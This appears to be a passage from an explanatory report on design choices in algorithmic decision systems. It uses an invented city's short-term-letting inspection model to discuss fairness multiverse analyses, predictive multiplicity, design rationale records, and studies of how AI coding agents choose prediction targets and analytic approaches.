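To compare the results they used a measure of unfairness called the *equalized odds difference*. For each racial group *g*, let TPR(*g*) be the true positive rate, the share of people with insurance whom the model correctly predicts to have it. Let FPR(*g*) be the false positive rate, the share of people without insurance whom the model wrongly predicts to have it. The measure is the largest gap in either rate between any two groups:

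max over all pairs *g*, *h* of max( |TPR(*g*) − TPR(*h*)| , |FPR(*g*) − FPR(*h*)| )

If the true positive rates of two groups are 0.80 and 0.65 and their false positive rates are 0.20 and 0.10, the gaps are 0.15 and 0.10, so the score is the larger gap, 0.15. A score of 0 means the rates are identical in all groups, and 1 is the worst possible score.

Across the 61,440 versions, the fairness measure ranged from 0 to 1. Its correlation with accuracy was only 0.19, so a team that picked the most accurate version would have learned little about how fair it was.

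Simson and colleagues then used a *variance decomposition* to measure how much of the variation came from each choice. This method divides the total variance of the unfairness scores into 511 shares, with one for each choice on its own, one for each pair of choices, and so on up to one for all nine together. A choice has a large share on its own if switching it moves the average score, and a pair has a large share if the effect of one choice depends on the other.

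The way the data was split into training and test sets accounted for the largest share, 37.5%. Developers can split at random, or they can *stratify*, which means keeping the proportions of some group or outcome the same in both sets. Few people would expect this choice to matter more than leaving race out of the model. The interaction between the split and the threshold accounted for another 31.3%, and the threshold alone for 8.1%. No other share reached 1%. One threshold, which flagged a fixed 10% of people, produced the least fair models when the split was stratified by outcome, and the fairest on average under every other kind of split. A team that studied the threshold without varying the split could therefore have concluded that this threshold was the least fair or the fairest, depending on the split it used.

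Some of the split's importance may come from the measure itself, which is the largest gap among nine racial groups. The smallest group makes up about 0.01% of the data, so one or two predictions can move its rate from 0 to 1, and the split affects how many of its members are in the test set. Simson, Draxler and colleagues acknowledge that taking the largest gap among many groups can exaggerate differences. Simson and colleagues got very similar results when they repeated the whole analysis with five other random seeds, so the split reliably affects the score. Whether it also affects how well the model treats people is less clear. They do not claim that the split would matter as much in other systems.

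A city can't easily build 61,440 models, but it may not need them all. Simson and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of 1% of the combinations, about 614 at a time, and recalculated the shares. The correlation with the full results averaged 0.996, which mostly reflects the few large shares. The correlation between the rankings, which gives the small shares equal weight, was only 0.53. A small sample is therefore enough to find the choices that matter most, but not to rank the minor ones.

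### A better measure of importance

Two of the same researchers have since found a fault in the method they used to calculate the shares. Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pinpointing Pivot Points* that the method trains a random forest to predict the results from the choices, then analyses the forest's predictions rather than the actual results. They tested it on a made-up example with three choices, each with two options. Switching either of the first two always changed accuracy by 5 percentage points, but whether it rose or fell depended on the other. Switching the third always changed accuracy by 4 points. The first two are therefore more important, but the old method ranked the third one first because the forest had partly failed to learn the interaction. Ordinary regression gave the first two no importance at all.

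Their alternative, called DECIDE, compares versions that differ in only one choice. Let *f*(*j*, *b*) be the result when the choice in question takes option *j* and all the other choices are fixed at *b*. The importance of the choice is

mean over all *b* of the variance of *f*(*j*, *b*) across the options *j*

In the made-up example, two accuracies that are 0.05 apart have a variance of 0.025² = 0.000625, and two that are 0.04 apart have a variance of 0.02² = 0.0004, so the ranking is correct.

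Rewolinski and colleagues also reanalysed five published multiverses. One concerned a disputed claim that hurricanes with female names kill more people. The choice of whether to take the logarithm of storm damage had almost no effect on average, but it was the third most important of seven choices once they counted its interactions with the others. They did not reanalyse the insurance study, so its percentages are best read as approximate. Its main finding probably still holds, because the fault tends to hide interactions and the study found a very large one anyway.

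Average importance can also understate a choice that rarely matters but does serious harm when it does. In another made-up example, with 12 choices and 4,096 versions, one choice had no effect unless six others were all set a certain way, when it cut accuracy by 30 percentage points. That choice ranked last by average importance, but first when Rewolinski and colleagues replaced the mean with the maximum and the variance with the range. A city might want both rankings, the average to find choices that affect many owners a little and the maximum to find those that occasionally do serious harm. DECIDE's drawback is that it needs the result of every version. Rewolinski and colleagues leave estimating the scores from a sample to future work.

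### One model, many fairness scores

The choices developers make when testing a finished model can matter as much as those they make when building it. Simson and colleagues evaluated each of their models in 28 ways without changing the model itself. They compared all racial groups separately or combined the minorities into one group, kept or removed the groups that had been missing from the training data, and used either the full test set or one of six parts of it, such as the residents of Los Angeles.

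For 94.5% of the models, the unfairness score varied by at least 0.9 across evaluations, on a scale from 0 to 1. One model with typical variation scored 0.638 under the standard evaluation and a perfect 0 under another. A second model went from 1, the worst possible score, to 0. Simson and colleagues use the term "fairness hacking" for exploiting this variation to make a model look good. A city could also get a flattering score innocently, for example by testing its model only on the one district with tidy records. Small groups probably account for part of the variation too, but that doesn't make a flattering score more trustworthy. If the invented city tells owners that its model treats neighbourhoods equally, it should also tell them how it tested this and what the other reasonable tests showed.

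### From the average to the individual

A fairness score describes groups, but the owner wants to know whether a different, equally good model would have left her alone. This is the question of predictive multiplicity, and the answer seems to vary widely between settings.

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, studied models that diagnose patients from medical images. They trained four types of neural network on each of five sets of images, repeating each combination 50 times and changing only the random starting values in the network's last layer. Of the resulting 1,000 models, all but two were statistically indistinguishable from the best of their kind. The share of images on which the 50 models did not all agree still ranged from 1.2%, for one type of network on blood cells, to 50%, for another on breast ultrasound.

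The 50% figure needs some care, because it counts an image even if only one model disagreed with the rest. "Indistinguishable" can also mean only that the test set was too small to reveal a difference. With one type of network, the accuracy of the ultrasound models differed by up to 16%, and the test still could not tell them apart. Larger networks made the ultrasound diagnoses more accurate and more stable, so better modelling can remove some of the arbitrariness. For the rest, Lockfisch and colleagues suggest running several models and sending the cases on which they disagree to a human expert. Agreement does not guarantee a correct answer, however, since all 50 models were wrong about some images.

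Results from Catalonia are more reassuring. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, used prison records to build 78 models that predict whether a released prisoner will return to prison within five years. The models were about equally accurate and equally fair but weighted the same facts quite differently. Two models picked at random made the same prediction about a person 91% of the time, and all 78 made the same prediction for roughly 70% of people. Most of the remaining people had scores close to the threshold.

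The models could have disagreed more. Singh and Castillo prove a limit on how far a set of models can disagree, given how often they are wrong. If 78 models each misclassify a third of the people, and the errors are spread evenly, a randomly chosen pair could disagree in as many as 45% of cases. In Catalonia, the models mostly misclassified the same people. Singh and Castillo suspect that their requirements contributed to the agreement, because they accepted only models in which progress in rehabilitation never raises a person's risk and error rates are similar across groups. All the models also had the same target and inputs, so the study does not cover those choices, which an affected person might most want to dispute.

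For the remaining 30%, Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest risk that any of the models assigns. Compared with a typical single model, this cut the share of people wrongly labelled as likely to return from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of returning prisoners it missed from 17% to 31%. They defend the policy with the legal principle of deciding in the defendant's favour when in doubt. The case for this rule is less obvious when a mistake leads to an hour with an inspector rather than the loss of someone's freedom.

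Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, followed the disagreement through to the final decision. They built two models that scored applicants to a selective American university from 1 to 10. The only difference was that one model was trained on one year of past admissions and the other on two. The models were about equally accurate, but they gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants. This figure is not comparable with the 30% in Catalonia, because even a one-point gap counts as a difference. Even so, the gap averaged 1.5 points.

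Lee and colleagues then randomly chose which of the two scores the admissions officers would see. Among applicants whose scores differed, seeing the higher one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This is good evidence that the officers did not follow the score blindly. It doesn't rule out a modest effect, because the margin of error extends to a rise of about 1 percentage point, and only about 4% of these applicants were admitted. The officers also read essays and references, and the university never used the score as a cut-off. In the invented city, the score alone decides whom to inspect, so no human judgment would offset the difference between two models.

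### Twenty-four designs for one owner

Suppose the city varies four of the design choices on its list. It could predict findings of illegal letting or the number of nights over the limit, include the street code or leave it out, train on five years of cases or two, and set the threshold to inspect 100, 200 or 300 homes. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 designs. The city needs to train only eight models, because it can apply all three thresholds to each. Scores for different targets are on different scales, so the table gives the owner's rank among the 1,000 reports instead.

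| Target | Street code | Years of data | Her rank | Inspect 100 | Inspect 200 | Inspect 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | In | 5 | 160 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Findings | In | 2 | 85 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nights | In | 5 | 190 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nights | In | 2 | 95 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Findings | Out | 5 | 240 | No | No | Yes |
| Findings | Out | 2 | 180 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nights | Out | 5 | 340 | No | No | No |
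| Nights | Out | 2 | 270 | No | No | Yes |

The city's actual design is the top row with 200 inspections. The city would inspect the owner under 14 of the 24 designs, including 10 of the 12 that use the street code and 4 of the 12 that do not. If the city had left out the street code and changed nothing else, it would not have inspected her.

Training on two years of data instead of five changes her result in 4 of 12 comparisons. Changing the target changes it in only 2 of 12, both in designs without the street code. This is a small example of an interaction, because the target's effect depends on whether the design includes the street code. If an inspection counts as 1 and no inspection as 0, the DECIDE formula gives an importance of 0.139 for the threshold, 0.125 for the street, 0.083 for the training period and 0.042 for the target.

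The owner can now ask the city why it used the street code, since that choice directly affected her case and the choice of target hardly did. The order of importance could be quite different for an owner on a quieter street, and a choice of target that barely affects one owner might still move inspections from one neighbourhood to another. The city therefore needs to run the analysis for groups as well as for individuals who ask. It should also train each model with several random seeds, in case a rank such as 190 or 95 falls just on one side of the cutoff by chance.

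The figure of 14 out of 24 doesn't mean that there is a 58% chance that she is letting her home illegally, or a 42% chance that the city was wrong to inspect her. Freiesleben and colleagues' argument from predictive multiplicity applies to models that are equally good at the same task. Here the two targets are different tasks, and the three thresholds reflect different budgets rather than different assessments of her. In the city's own tests, the models without the street code are also somewhat worse at finding violations, though those tests may share the bias towards streets that inspectors already visited.

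### Who decides what is defensible

The result also depends on which options are on the list. If the council would never pay for fewer than 200 inspections, the designs that allow only 100 would be removed. The city would then inspect the owner under 12 of the remaining 16 designs, and the importance of the threshold would drop from 0.139 to 0.063, well below that of the street. If a lawyer instead ruled out the street code as a stand-in for who lives where, the count would be 4 out of 12. If the head of enforcement insisted on the street code because it finds more violations, the count would be 10 out of 12. Nobody has to falsify anything to get these different answers. Adding a third training period of 18 months that gives the same results as two years would also change the count, to 23 out of 36.

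Rewolinski and colleagues, who use multiverse analysis, warn that leaving out a choice or an option changes their importance scores. Adding every conceivable option does not solve this problem. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) notes that there is no "correct" multiverse and that many poorly justified alternatives can hide real effects. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) mentions a study with 3.6 billion combinations. A critic said the study exaggerated the uncertainty because most of the combinations were inferior.

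One response is to ask people outside the team. Simson, Draxler and colleagues asked 517 visitors to a music-themed citizen science website to make design choices for the insurance model. They wrote the questions in plain language and explained the trade-offs. For each question, fewer than 10% of participants said they did not understand it, though many skipped questions. About half chose to include every racial group in the training data, out of 511 possible combinations of groups. Most of the researchers in the COMPAS review had not included every group. The most popular design overall came close to the best available trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

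But the second most popular choice of training data was to use only people who identify as White. When participants had to choose between two definitions of fairness, they split almost evenly. They were also volunteers considering a hypothetical system, so their own insurance didn't depend on it. By asking the public, the invented city can learn that an option its staff took for granted looks strange to outsiders, or that an option they never considered has wide support. Asking can't make an option defensible, and the city would still have to decide whether to ask the owners, their neighbours or everyone who needs a place to live.

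## Recording the reason for a choice

The street code decided the owner's case, so she asks why the city used it. If the data scientist who added the street code has left, and the manager who approved it only vaguely remembers a meeting, the city may be unable to answer her. It could have avoided this by keeping a *rationale record*, a dated document that sets out a choice, the alternatives, the reason, the evidence and who decided.

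Such records also help the people who write them. In *Representing Hard-to-Formalise, Contextualised, Multidisciplinary, Organisational Knowledge* (1997), Buckingham Shum imagines a project team that rejects several ideas in June. By September circumstances have changed, and the team looks up the old debate and finds that some of the rejected ideas would now work. Notes that covered only the winning idea would not have helped the team find them.

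### Formats for reasons and formats for facts

The oldest format is the issue-based information system, or IBIS, which Kunz and Rittel (1970) introduced in *Issues as Elements of Information Systems*. Rittel, who taught design, thought of planning as an argument among people who may not agree on what the problem is. An IBIS record is a tree with an *issue* at the top, such as whether the model should use the street as an input. The next level lists *positions* on the issue (yes, no, or only the district), and each position has *arguments* for and against it. "Violations cluster by street" supports the first position, and "they cluster because we keep inspecting the same streets" counts against it. An argument may raise a new issue, such as how to find out where illegal letting really happens, which is then added to the tree.

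Branham, Harrison and McCrickard, in *Making Design Rationale Matter*, stress that Rittel's purpose was political. He believed that planners' decisions always involve values, and he wanted more people to see the argument and join in. IBIS is therefore good at preserving disagreement, including the views of those who lost, but less good at showing how the argument ended, because the basic notation has no element for the final decision. Compendium, a later program that Buckingham Shum, Selvin and colleagues (2005) describe in *Hypermedia Support for Argumentation-Based Rationale*, adds one.

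MacLean and colleagues proposed a second format, questions, options and criteria (QOC). The textbook chapter *HCI in the software process* describes how a team writes down a question, the options for answering it, and the criteria for judging them. The team draws a solid line between an option and a criterion if the option does well on it and a dashed line if it does badly, then puts a box around the chosen option. Whereas IBIS records a discussion as it happens, QOC organizes the possibilities, often afterwards, and its questions need not be the ones people actually asked.

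A QOC diagram shows which options the team compared, but not how important each criterion was relative to the others. Suppose that using the street code helps the city find violations but concentrates needless visits on a few streets, and that leaving it out has the opposite effects. The diagram would have two solid lines, two dashed lines and a box around "use the street code", but the owner would still not know why the team put finding violations first.

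Software teams are more likely to know the third format, the *architecture decision record*, which Michael Nygard of the software firm Cognitect proposed in *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011). It is a text file of one or two pages, stored with the program's code. It has a title and four other parts:

- the context, meaning the pressures on the decision in neutral language
- the decision itself, in full sentences beginning "We will"
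- its status, such as proposed, accepted or superseded
- the consequences, including the bad ones

Each record covers one decision and has a number that the team never reuses. If the team reverses a decision, it keeps the old record and marks it as superseded. The format has no separate section for rejected alternatives or evidence, so a team can follow it exactly and leave both out.

Datasheets and model cards mostly contain facts. Winecoff and Bogen (2024) reviewed 37 proposed ways of documenting AI in *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit. Data documents typically cover what each row represents, where the data came from, what the team excluded and how it filled gaps. Model documents cover the type of model, how the team trained and tested it, and what people should not use it for. The invented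 city's datasheet might contain the line "Missing floor areas: replaced with the average". That line is useful, especially to someone who lives on a houseboat, but it doesn't give the team's reason for using the average.

The British regulator, the ICO, asks for more. Its *Documentation* lists what to record at each stage, including reasons, such as why each element of the data is there and why the team labelled the data as it did. For the system's specifications, it asks for the alternatives "and why they were not chosen". It doesn't prescribe a form and lets organisations decide how much detail a system needs. A program that recommends films needs less than one that screens job applicants.

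These formats suit different choices, and a city could reasonably use several of them.

| Choice in the invented city | Suitable format | Why |
|---|---|---|
| What the model should predict | IBIS notes from the meetings, then a one-page decision record | People disagree about the problem itself, and the losing arguments may matter later |
| Whether to use the street code | QOC, plus test results and the priority of each criterion | There are a few clear options, and the team can test them all |
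| The threshold of 0.60 | Architecture decision record | The threshold follows from the inspection budget, so a new budget calls for a new record |
| Which years and fields the data cover | Datasheet, with a sentence of explanation for each disputed field | Most of the content is description |
| Random seed and default settings | A comment in the code | Nobody weighed any options, and "default, not considered" is an honest entry |

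How useful QOC is also depends on how people are working. Buckingham Shum (1995) found that laying out separate, competing options was a poor fit when designers were gradually developing one complex idea. A data scientist who spends three weeks improving a single model has no set of competing options to record. A short decision record at the end of each week would probably capture more of what she did.

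### A full record and a weak one

The table shows a weak record and a full record of the decision to use the street code. The full record combines parts of all three formats for recording reasons. Its figures come from an imaginary test in which the city ranked 1,000 past investigations and looked at the 200 with the highest scores. A "needless visit" is a visit to a home with no violation.

| Part | Full record | Weak record |
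|---|---|---|
| Question | Should the model see the street on which a reported home stands? | Location features |
| Options | A: the street. B: only the district. C: neither. | We evaluated several feature sets. |
| Criteria | 1. Violations found in 200 visits. 2. Few needless visits on the ten streets we have investigated most. The council told us to put the first criterion ahead of the second. | Performance |
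| Evidence | We tested the options on 3 March, on 1,000 investigations that we had kept out of training. Violations found: A 140, B 136, C 128. Needless visits on the ten streets: A 33, B 27, C 22. | Adding location improved the model. |
| Objections | A tenants' group argued that violations seem to cluster only because we keep returning to the same streets. Our test can't settle this, since it relies on the same investigations. Our lawyer pointed out that a street also reflects who lives there. We have not yet checked which groups get more visits. | None outstanding |
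| Foreseeable harm | Innocent owners on the ten streets will get more visits. In the test, A led to 11 more needless visits there than C, although it led to 12 fewer across the city. | Low, because an inspector checks every case |
| Decision | Use A. It found 4 more violations than B and 12 more than C, and we put that first. | Include the street code, in line with risk-based enforcement. |
| Person responsible | E. Visser, head of enforcement | Project team |
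| Date | 14 March 2025, before launch | First quarter |
| Reopen if | Needless visits on the ten streets exceed 40 in a year, B or C comes within 3 violations of A in the yearly test, or the city starts to inspect some homes by lot, which would let us test the first objection. | We will review this regularly. |

The main fault of the weak record, even if everything in it is true, is that its reason would have served equally well for the opposite decision. If the city had left the street code out, the record could still have said "in line with proportionate enforcement". A useful check on any record is to swap the chosen option for a rejected one and see whether the reason still makes sense. The reason in the full record doesn't make sense for option C, because option C did not find the most violations.

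The weak record also gives the owner nothing to check. "Improved the model" might mean that it found 12 more violations or only one more. The record doesn't name the other options, so she can't ask for one of them. Its entry on harm describes the inspector as a safeguard, but the inspector's visit itself harms an innocent owner. The record gives no name, exact date or condition for reopening the decision, so she doesn't know whom to write to or what would change that person's mind.

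A complete record can describe a poor decision, and in this one her adviser can easily find a good argument against the city. Compared with option B, using the street found only 4 more violations in 200 visits, which could easily be chance, and led to 6 more needless visits on the ten streets. The adviser could reasonably propose switching to the district.

### When to write the record

A team that waits until the end of a project to record its reasons will have forgotten some of them, and some of its members will have left. Parnas and Clements (1986), in *A Rational Design Process*, observe that people who document a system near its completion take the major decisions for granted and write down the small details they are afraid of forgetting. The city's team, for example, might describe how it stored dates but not why it wanted a model.

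Writing reasons down during the work is also difficult. Horner and Atwood (2006), in *Design Rationale*, point out that designers think hardest about their choices when something has gone wrong, which is also when they are least able to stop and take notes. The task is demanding even in a calm meeting. Buckingham Shum, Selvin and colleagues describe research in which software designers learned to use QOC on paper. The designers had to separate ideas that someone had expressed together, decide whether each was a question, an option or a criterion, name it briefly, and connect it to the rest. A trained person can do this instead, building the diagram during the meeting and checking it with everyone there. Horner and Atwood discuss a less expensive solution, which is to take rough notes at the time and structure them later.

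*Making Argumentation Serve Design* (1996) notes that designers make some decisions without consciously reasoning about them, so part of the rationale has to be reconstructed afterwards. It also warns against trying to record everything, because many choices are trivial and recording them all would take effort away from the design itself.

For an important choice such as the street code, it seems best to write the question, options and criteria before running the test. The evaluations by Simson and colleagues showed that there are many reasonable ways to score a model, and a team that sees the results first can pick the criterion on which its favourite wins. In the full record above, option C would have won if the spread of needless visits had been the top criterion. The team should add the reason and the objections on the day it decides, while the people who objected can still correct the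 wording.

If nobody recorded the reason at the time, a late record is better than none, provided it gives the date it was written and lists its sources, such as old emails or earlier versions of the code.

### Tidying up the story

Parnas and Clements would go further than filling gaps. They argue that nobody has ever designed software by reasoning step by step from a clear statement of what it should do, and that probably nobody ever will. Clients don't know exactly what they want. Designers discover some facts only after the work has started, and then have to go back. People reuse an old program because it is cheaper, or try out an idea they happen to like. Parnas and Clements advise teams to "fake it" by writing the documents they would have produced if they had worked rationally. When the design changes, the team rewrites the documents as though the new design had been the plan from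 the start.

Parnas and Clements compare this tidying with mathematics, where the first proof of a theorem is often tortuous and the published one is short and clean. Readers want to know why the theorem is true, and few care how its discoverer got there. Similarly, a programmer who has to repair a system wants to understand it as it is now. One important exception to the tidying, according to Parnas and Clements, is that the documents should include every alternative the designers considered and the reasons for rejecting it. As evidence that careful documents are worth the effort, they cite a single document from their own group's project. It describes the requirements for an aircraft's software, and testers were still using it years after the software went into service.

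Suppose the street code got into the first version of the model only because it was already in the file. Eighteen months later, after some complaints, the team compared options A, B and C, and A found the most violations. A tidied record would give that comparison as the reason for using the street. This wouldn't harm a programmer, since the comparison is a good reason to leave the code alone. But the owner would conclude that the city had considered the harm to streets like hers before it sent anyone there. She also wouldn't learn that the people who ran the test had already been using the street code for a year and a half. If she knew, she might look harder at their choice of criteria.

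Nygard's rule about superseded records is the opposite of Parnas and Clements's rule about rewriting, but the city can follow both by keeping two sets of documents. One is a tidy description of the current system, which the team can rewrite at any time, and the other is a series of dated records that nobody edits afterwards. In the example, the first dated record would contain the sentence "We included the street because it was in the file and did not consider leaving it out", and the second would contain the comparison. The dates keep a later justification from passing as the original reason, but separate checks are needed to establish whether a stated reason was the real one.

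### Who does the work and who benefits

There is little good evidence that recording design reasons is worth the effort. Horner and Atwood ask why so many more papers describe systems for recording rationale than report success with them. Branham and colleagues reviewed forty years of research and found that few of these systems were used in industry. Most tests took place in laboratories, and the claims that the systems were useful and usable remained unproven.

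Conklin and Yakemovic, who wrote *A Process-Oriented Approach to Design Rationale* (1991), were among the few to try the idea outside the laboratory. They worked on gIBIS, a version of IBIS that shows the argument as an on-screen diagram. Buckingham Shum, Selvin and colleagues, a group that includes Conklin, later described its industrial trial as a limited success. The trial encouraged Conklin and others to turn the idea into a commercial product, QuestMap. A few organisations used QuestMap heavily for long periods, but it did not survive in the market. The same group says they learned from it that people get more out of meetings once they have learned to think in terms of issues and positions. This suggests that the skill matters more than the software, although the group had spent years promoting the method.

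Horner and Atwood cite Karsenty's study of design evaluation meetings, in which questions about the reasons for a design were by far the most common. The rationale documents answered only 41% of those questions. Sometimes the writers had left out a question, an option or a criterion that a reader later needed. If designers can't predict what other designers will ask, the city's data scientists will probably do worse at predicting what a homeowner will ask. They could show a draft to someone from another department and add answers to that person's questions.

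Part of the trouble with recording reasons is that the work can fall to people who don't benefit from it. Grudin (1988), in *Why CSCW Applications Fail*, found that software used by groups often fails because some people have to do extra work while others get the benefit. His simplest example is a program that schedules meetings by searching everyone's electronic calendar for a free time. The manager who calls the meeting benefits, but her staff have to keep calendars they don't otherwise need. They don't bother, so the program books meetings when they are busy.

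Rationale records have a severe form of the same problem. The data scientist who spends an afternoon on the street code may never meet the people who benefit, such as the owner, her adviser or whoever takes over the job in three years. The record may even embarrass the data scientist. Shortening it doesn't necessarily help, because Horner and Atwood note that saving the writer effort often just shifts the work to the reader, who is left with an incomplete record.

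Grudin recommends giving everyone who has to do the work a direct benefit from it, or else reducing or rewarding the work. Buckingham Shum, Selvin and colleagues similarly aim for a record that is useful immediately as well as later. The city's data scientist might benefit immediately because writing down option B makes her test it, or because a signed record protects her when someone asks why she followed the council's priorities. The city could also include the afternoon of work in the project plan, so that she doesn't have to do it in the evening.

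Architecture decision records come closest to this, since they are short and the team itself uses them. Cognitect's programmers had been writing them for about three months when Nygard reported on the results. All of the six to ten developers who had worked on the projects said they appreciated the background the records gave them. That is encouraging, but the group was small, the firm was judging its own method, and it had no comparison with projects that kept no records. The need for such records is easy to believe, though. Runde and Keeling, two engineers who adopted the format at IBM, describe how Runde spent his first two months there reading requirements and chasing people by email and phone to find out what the team could build.

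### How much documentation people produce

People often leave records of plain facts incomplete, even though these are easier to write than records of reasons. In *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, Appel (2025) cites a study in which fewer than half of the models had a model card, although their developers had been encouraged to provide one. Developers usually filled in the sections on training and citation, but fewer than 20% of the cards had anything on risks, limitations and bias, or on environmental impact. The owner would care most about the risks and limitations, which also take the most thought to describe.

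Appel gives the effort involved as one important cause. She also cites a survey of 146 practitioners, which found that documentation for ordinary software commonly contained errors and gaps, mainly because people lacked the time to write it. Winecoff and Bogen reviewed 21 empirical studies of AI documentation and found mixed evidence that it informs people, helps teams work together and makes developers think about ethics. Some of the benefit is supposed to come from writing the documentation, so even a complete form may achieve little if someone fills it in after the launch.

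Tools built into the programs that developers already use could reduce the effort. Appel prefers interactive tools, which help developers examine the model as they document it, to fully automatic ones, which often introduce errors. She accepts that an automatic document may be better than nothing. In the city's case, software can reliably count the rows that a filter removed or copy the model's settings into a file, and nobody should have to do this by hand. It could also detect that somebody has added the street code and prompt her for the reason. Only she can supply it, and she may well enter something as vague as "improves performance" if she has to fill in a box before she can continue.

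### Keeping records up to date

An accurate record can become misleading if the system changes and nobody updates the record. Suppose a programmer fixes a bug by replacing the street code with the full postcode and doesn't know that the record exists. The city would then send the owner an explanation of an input the model no longer uses. Nygard recommends keeping records short and storing them with the code, arguing that nobody ever updates large documents. This makes the record easier to find, but a programmer can still change the code without checking it.

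More elaborate methods can detect the mismatch. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how organisations put responsible AI principles into practice. Some of the systems it describes compute a *hash*, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, for the data, the code, the settings and the finished model. If anyone changes one of these, its hash no longer matches the stored one. The city could store the hash of the model's list of inputs in the record on the street code. When the programmer switched to postcodes, the software would block the release of the new version until someone confirmed the old record or wrote a new one.

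A fingerprint shows only that something changed, and a person still has to record why. Nirujan and colleagues find less research on this part. Most of the studies concentrate on a model's deployment and what follows, with much less attention to labelling data and choosing features, the stages to which the target and the street code belong. Few propose concrete ways of assigning responsibility to people. Many of the methods are also still prototypes, and few studies have followed them for long in working organisations, so the city can't be sure that its staff would keep such a system going.

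The city can keep the work manageable by writing full records only for the four choices it varied in the owner's 24 designs. Each of the other choices on the list needs only a line, which can be "default, not considered" if that is true. Four records are few enough for someone to reread every year, check against the conditions for reopening them, and replace if the reason no longer holds.

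## Recording reasons when AI makes the design choices

Recording a rationale presupposes that somebody had a reason. Suppose the city's data scientist had a *coding agent*, a language model that writes programs, runs them and revises them with little supervision, write the model's code. She gave it five years of reports, 5,000 in all, and asked for a model to rank new ones. The floor area was missing from 200 of the old reports, and the agent filled the gaps with the average, 85 square metres. She never looked at that line of code. If the owner of a houseboat asks why the city put his floor area at 85 square metres, nobody at the city can give him a reason, because nobody there made the choice.

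This division of labour is common. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take. The agent made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as what code to write. A language model read the transcripts and judged who had made each decision, so the figures are rough. Filling in a missing floor area would count as execution, although it affects how every houseboat scores.

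### Choosing what to predict

Of all the design choices, the target is probably the one a city should be least willing to leave to an agent. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tested language models on one difficulty in choosing a target, *decision dependency*, which arises when past decisions changed the outcomes in the data.

Suppose the city wants to know which addresses will draw another complaint within six months if no inspector visits. Inspectors visited 50 of 100 similar homes, and 10 of those drew another complaint. Of the 50 homes they didn't visit, 30 drew another complaint. A model trained on all 100 predicts a 40% risk, but the risk without a visit is 60%. The model ranks these homes too low because visits prevent so many complaints there.

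Let *X* be the recorded facts about a home, and let *T* be 1 if an inspector visited and 0 if not. Let *Y* be 1 if another complaint followed and 0 if not, and let *Y*(0) be the value *Y* would have had without a visit. The city wants E[*Y*(0) | *X*], the expected value of *Y*(0) for a home with those facts. A model trained on every home estimates E[*Y* | *X*] instead. One remedy is to train only on the unvisited homes, which gives E[*Y* | *X*, *T* = 0]. This equals E[*Y*(0) | *X*] if there are unvisited homes of every kind and if, among homes with the same recorded facts, inspectors didn't choose the worse ones to visit. If they did, 60% is too low.

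Zhang and Coston gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic three tasks with this structure. The models had to write code to predict which children would be reported to a welfare hotline again if staff did not investigate, what patients would cost without extra care, and what jobseekers would earn without a training course. Each request described the task and the data, and came in seven versions with different amounts of guidance. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the 11 models tested, graded the code without running it. In the main check on the newer models, its verdicts on the code matched a human's in 104 of 105 cases.

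The table shows how often the code aimed at the right target. The researchers tested the six older models in August 2026, and the five newer ones were available in September.

| Task | Older models, no guidance | Newer models, no guidance | Newer models, told how past decisions affect outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0% | 23% | 100% |
| Healthcare | 0% | 2% | 99% |
| Employment | 20% | 78% | 99% |

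Without guidance, even the newer models aimed at the wrong target in 77% of the child-welfare answers and 98% of the healthcare ones. Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did better on employment because researchers have written so much about that dataset, which the models may have seen in training. A plain description of how past decisions affect outcomes fixed the newer models' code, but it raised the older models' success rate only to between 51% and 57%. The description helps only if the person writing the request already knows about the problem.

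The explanations that came with the code were better than the code. In 57% of the child-welfare answers that the newer models gave without guidance, the text included the point that past decisions had affected the outcomes, but the code did not account for this. Of these 86 answers, 63 included a warning that the predictions did not show what the risk would be without an investigation. A data scientist could use this warning to correct the target, but would miss it by copying only the code.

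The models often wrote correct code without stating the assumption behind it. When instructed to train only on people who had not received the intervention, the older models stated an assumption in 2.4% of their correct answers and the newer ones in 21%. For child welfare, the newer models did so in 36%, but more than half of those answers came from Claude Opus 5.5. The city could therefore get a sound predictive model with a record that doesn't mention how inspectors chose which homes to visit.

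The study covers only this one fault. The healthcare task used cost as its outcome, the same proxy that had disadvantaged Black patients in the commercial system, and Zhang and Coston did not test whether the models would flag this choice as a problem.

### Many agents, one dataset

When several options are defensible, an agent may choose a different one if it is run again. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 agents independently test six hypotheses on ten years of trading data for one investment fund. The middle half of the agents' estimates of how fast trading volume had changed spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. The choice between counting dollars and counting shares explained 95% of the variation, and the spread among agents that chose the same unit was at most 0.25 points.

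Gao and Xiao then had AI reviewers criticise each report, which barely reduced the disagreement. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports reduced it, but largely because the agents imitated those reports. The agents also tried fewer approaches than human researchers had on the same hypotheses, and different models consistently made different choices. If the city asks a second agent to check the first one's choices and the two agree, that may be only because both tend to make the same choices.

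The wording of a request can also affect what an AI analyst concludes. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran 4,946 analyses with four models on three datasets and varied how the request described the hypothesis. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference, but encouraging the agent to search for supporting results made a large one. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most encouraging wording than with the most sceptical, depending on the dataset. An AI auditor rejected a third of the runs, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

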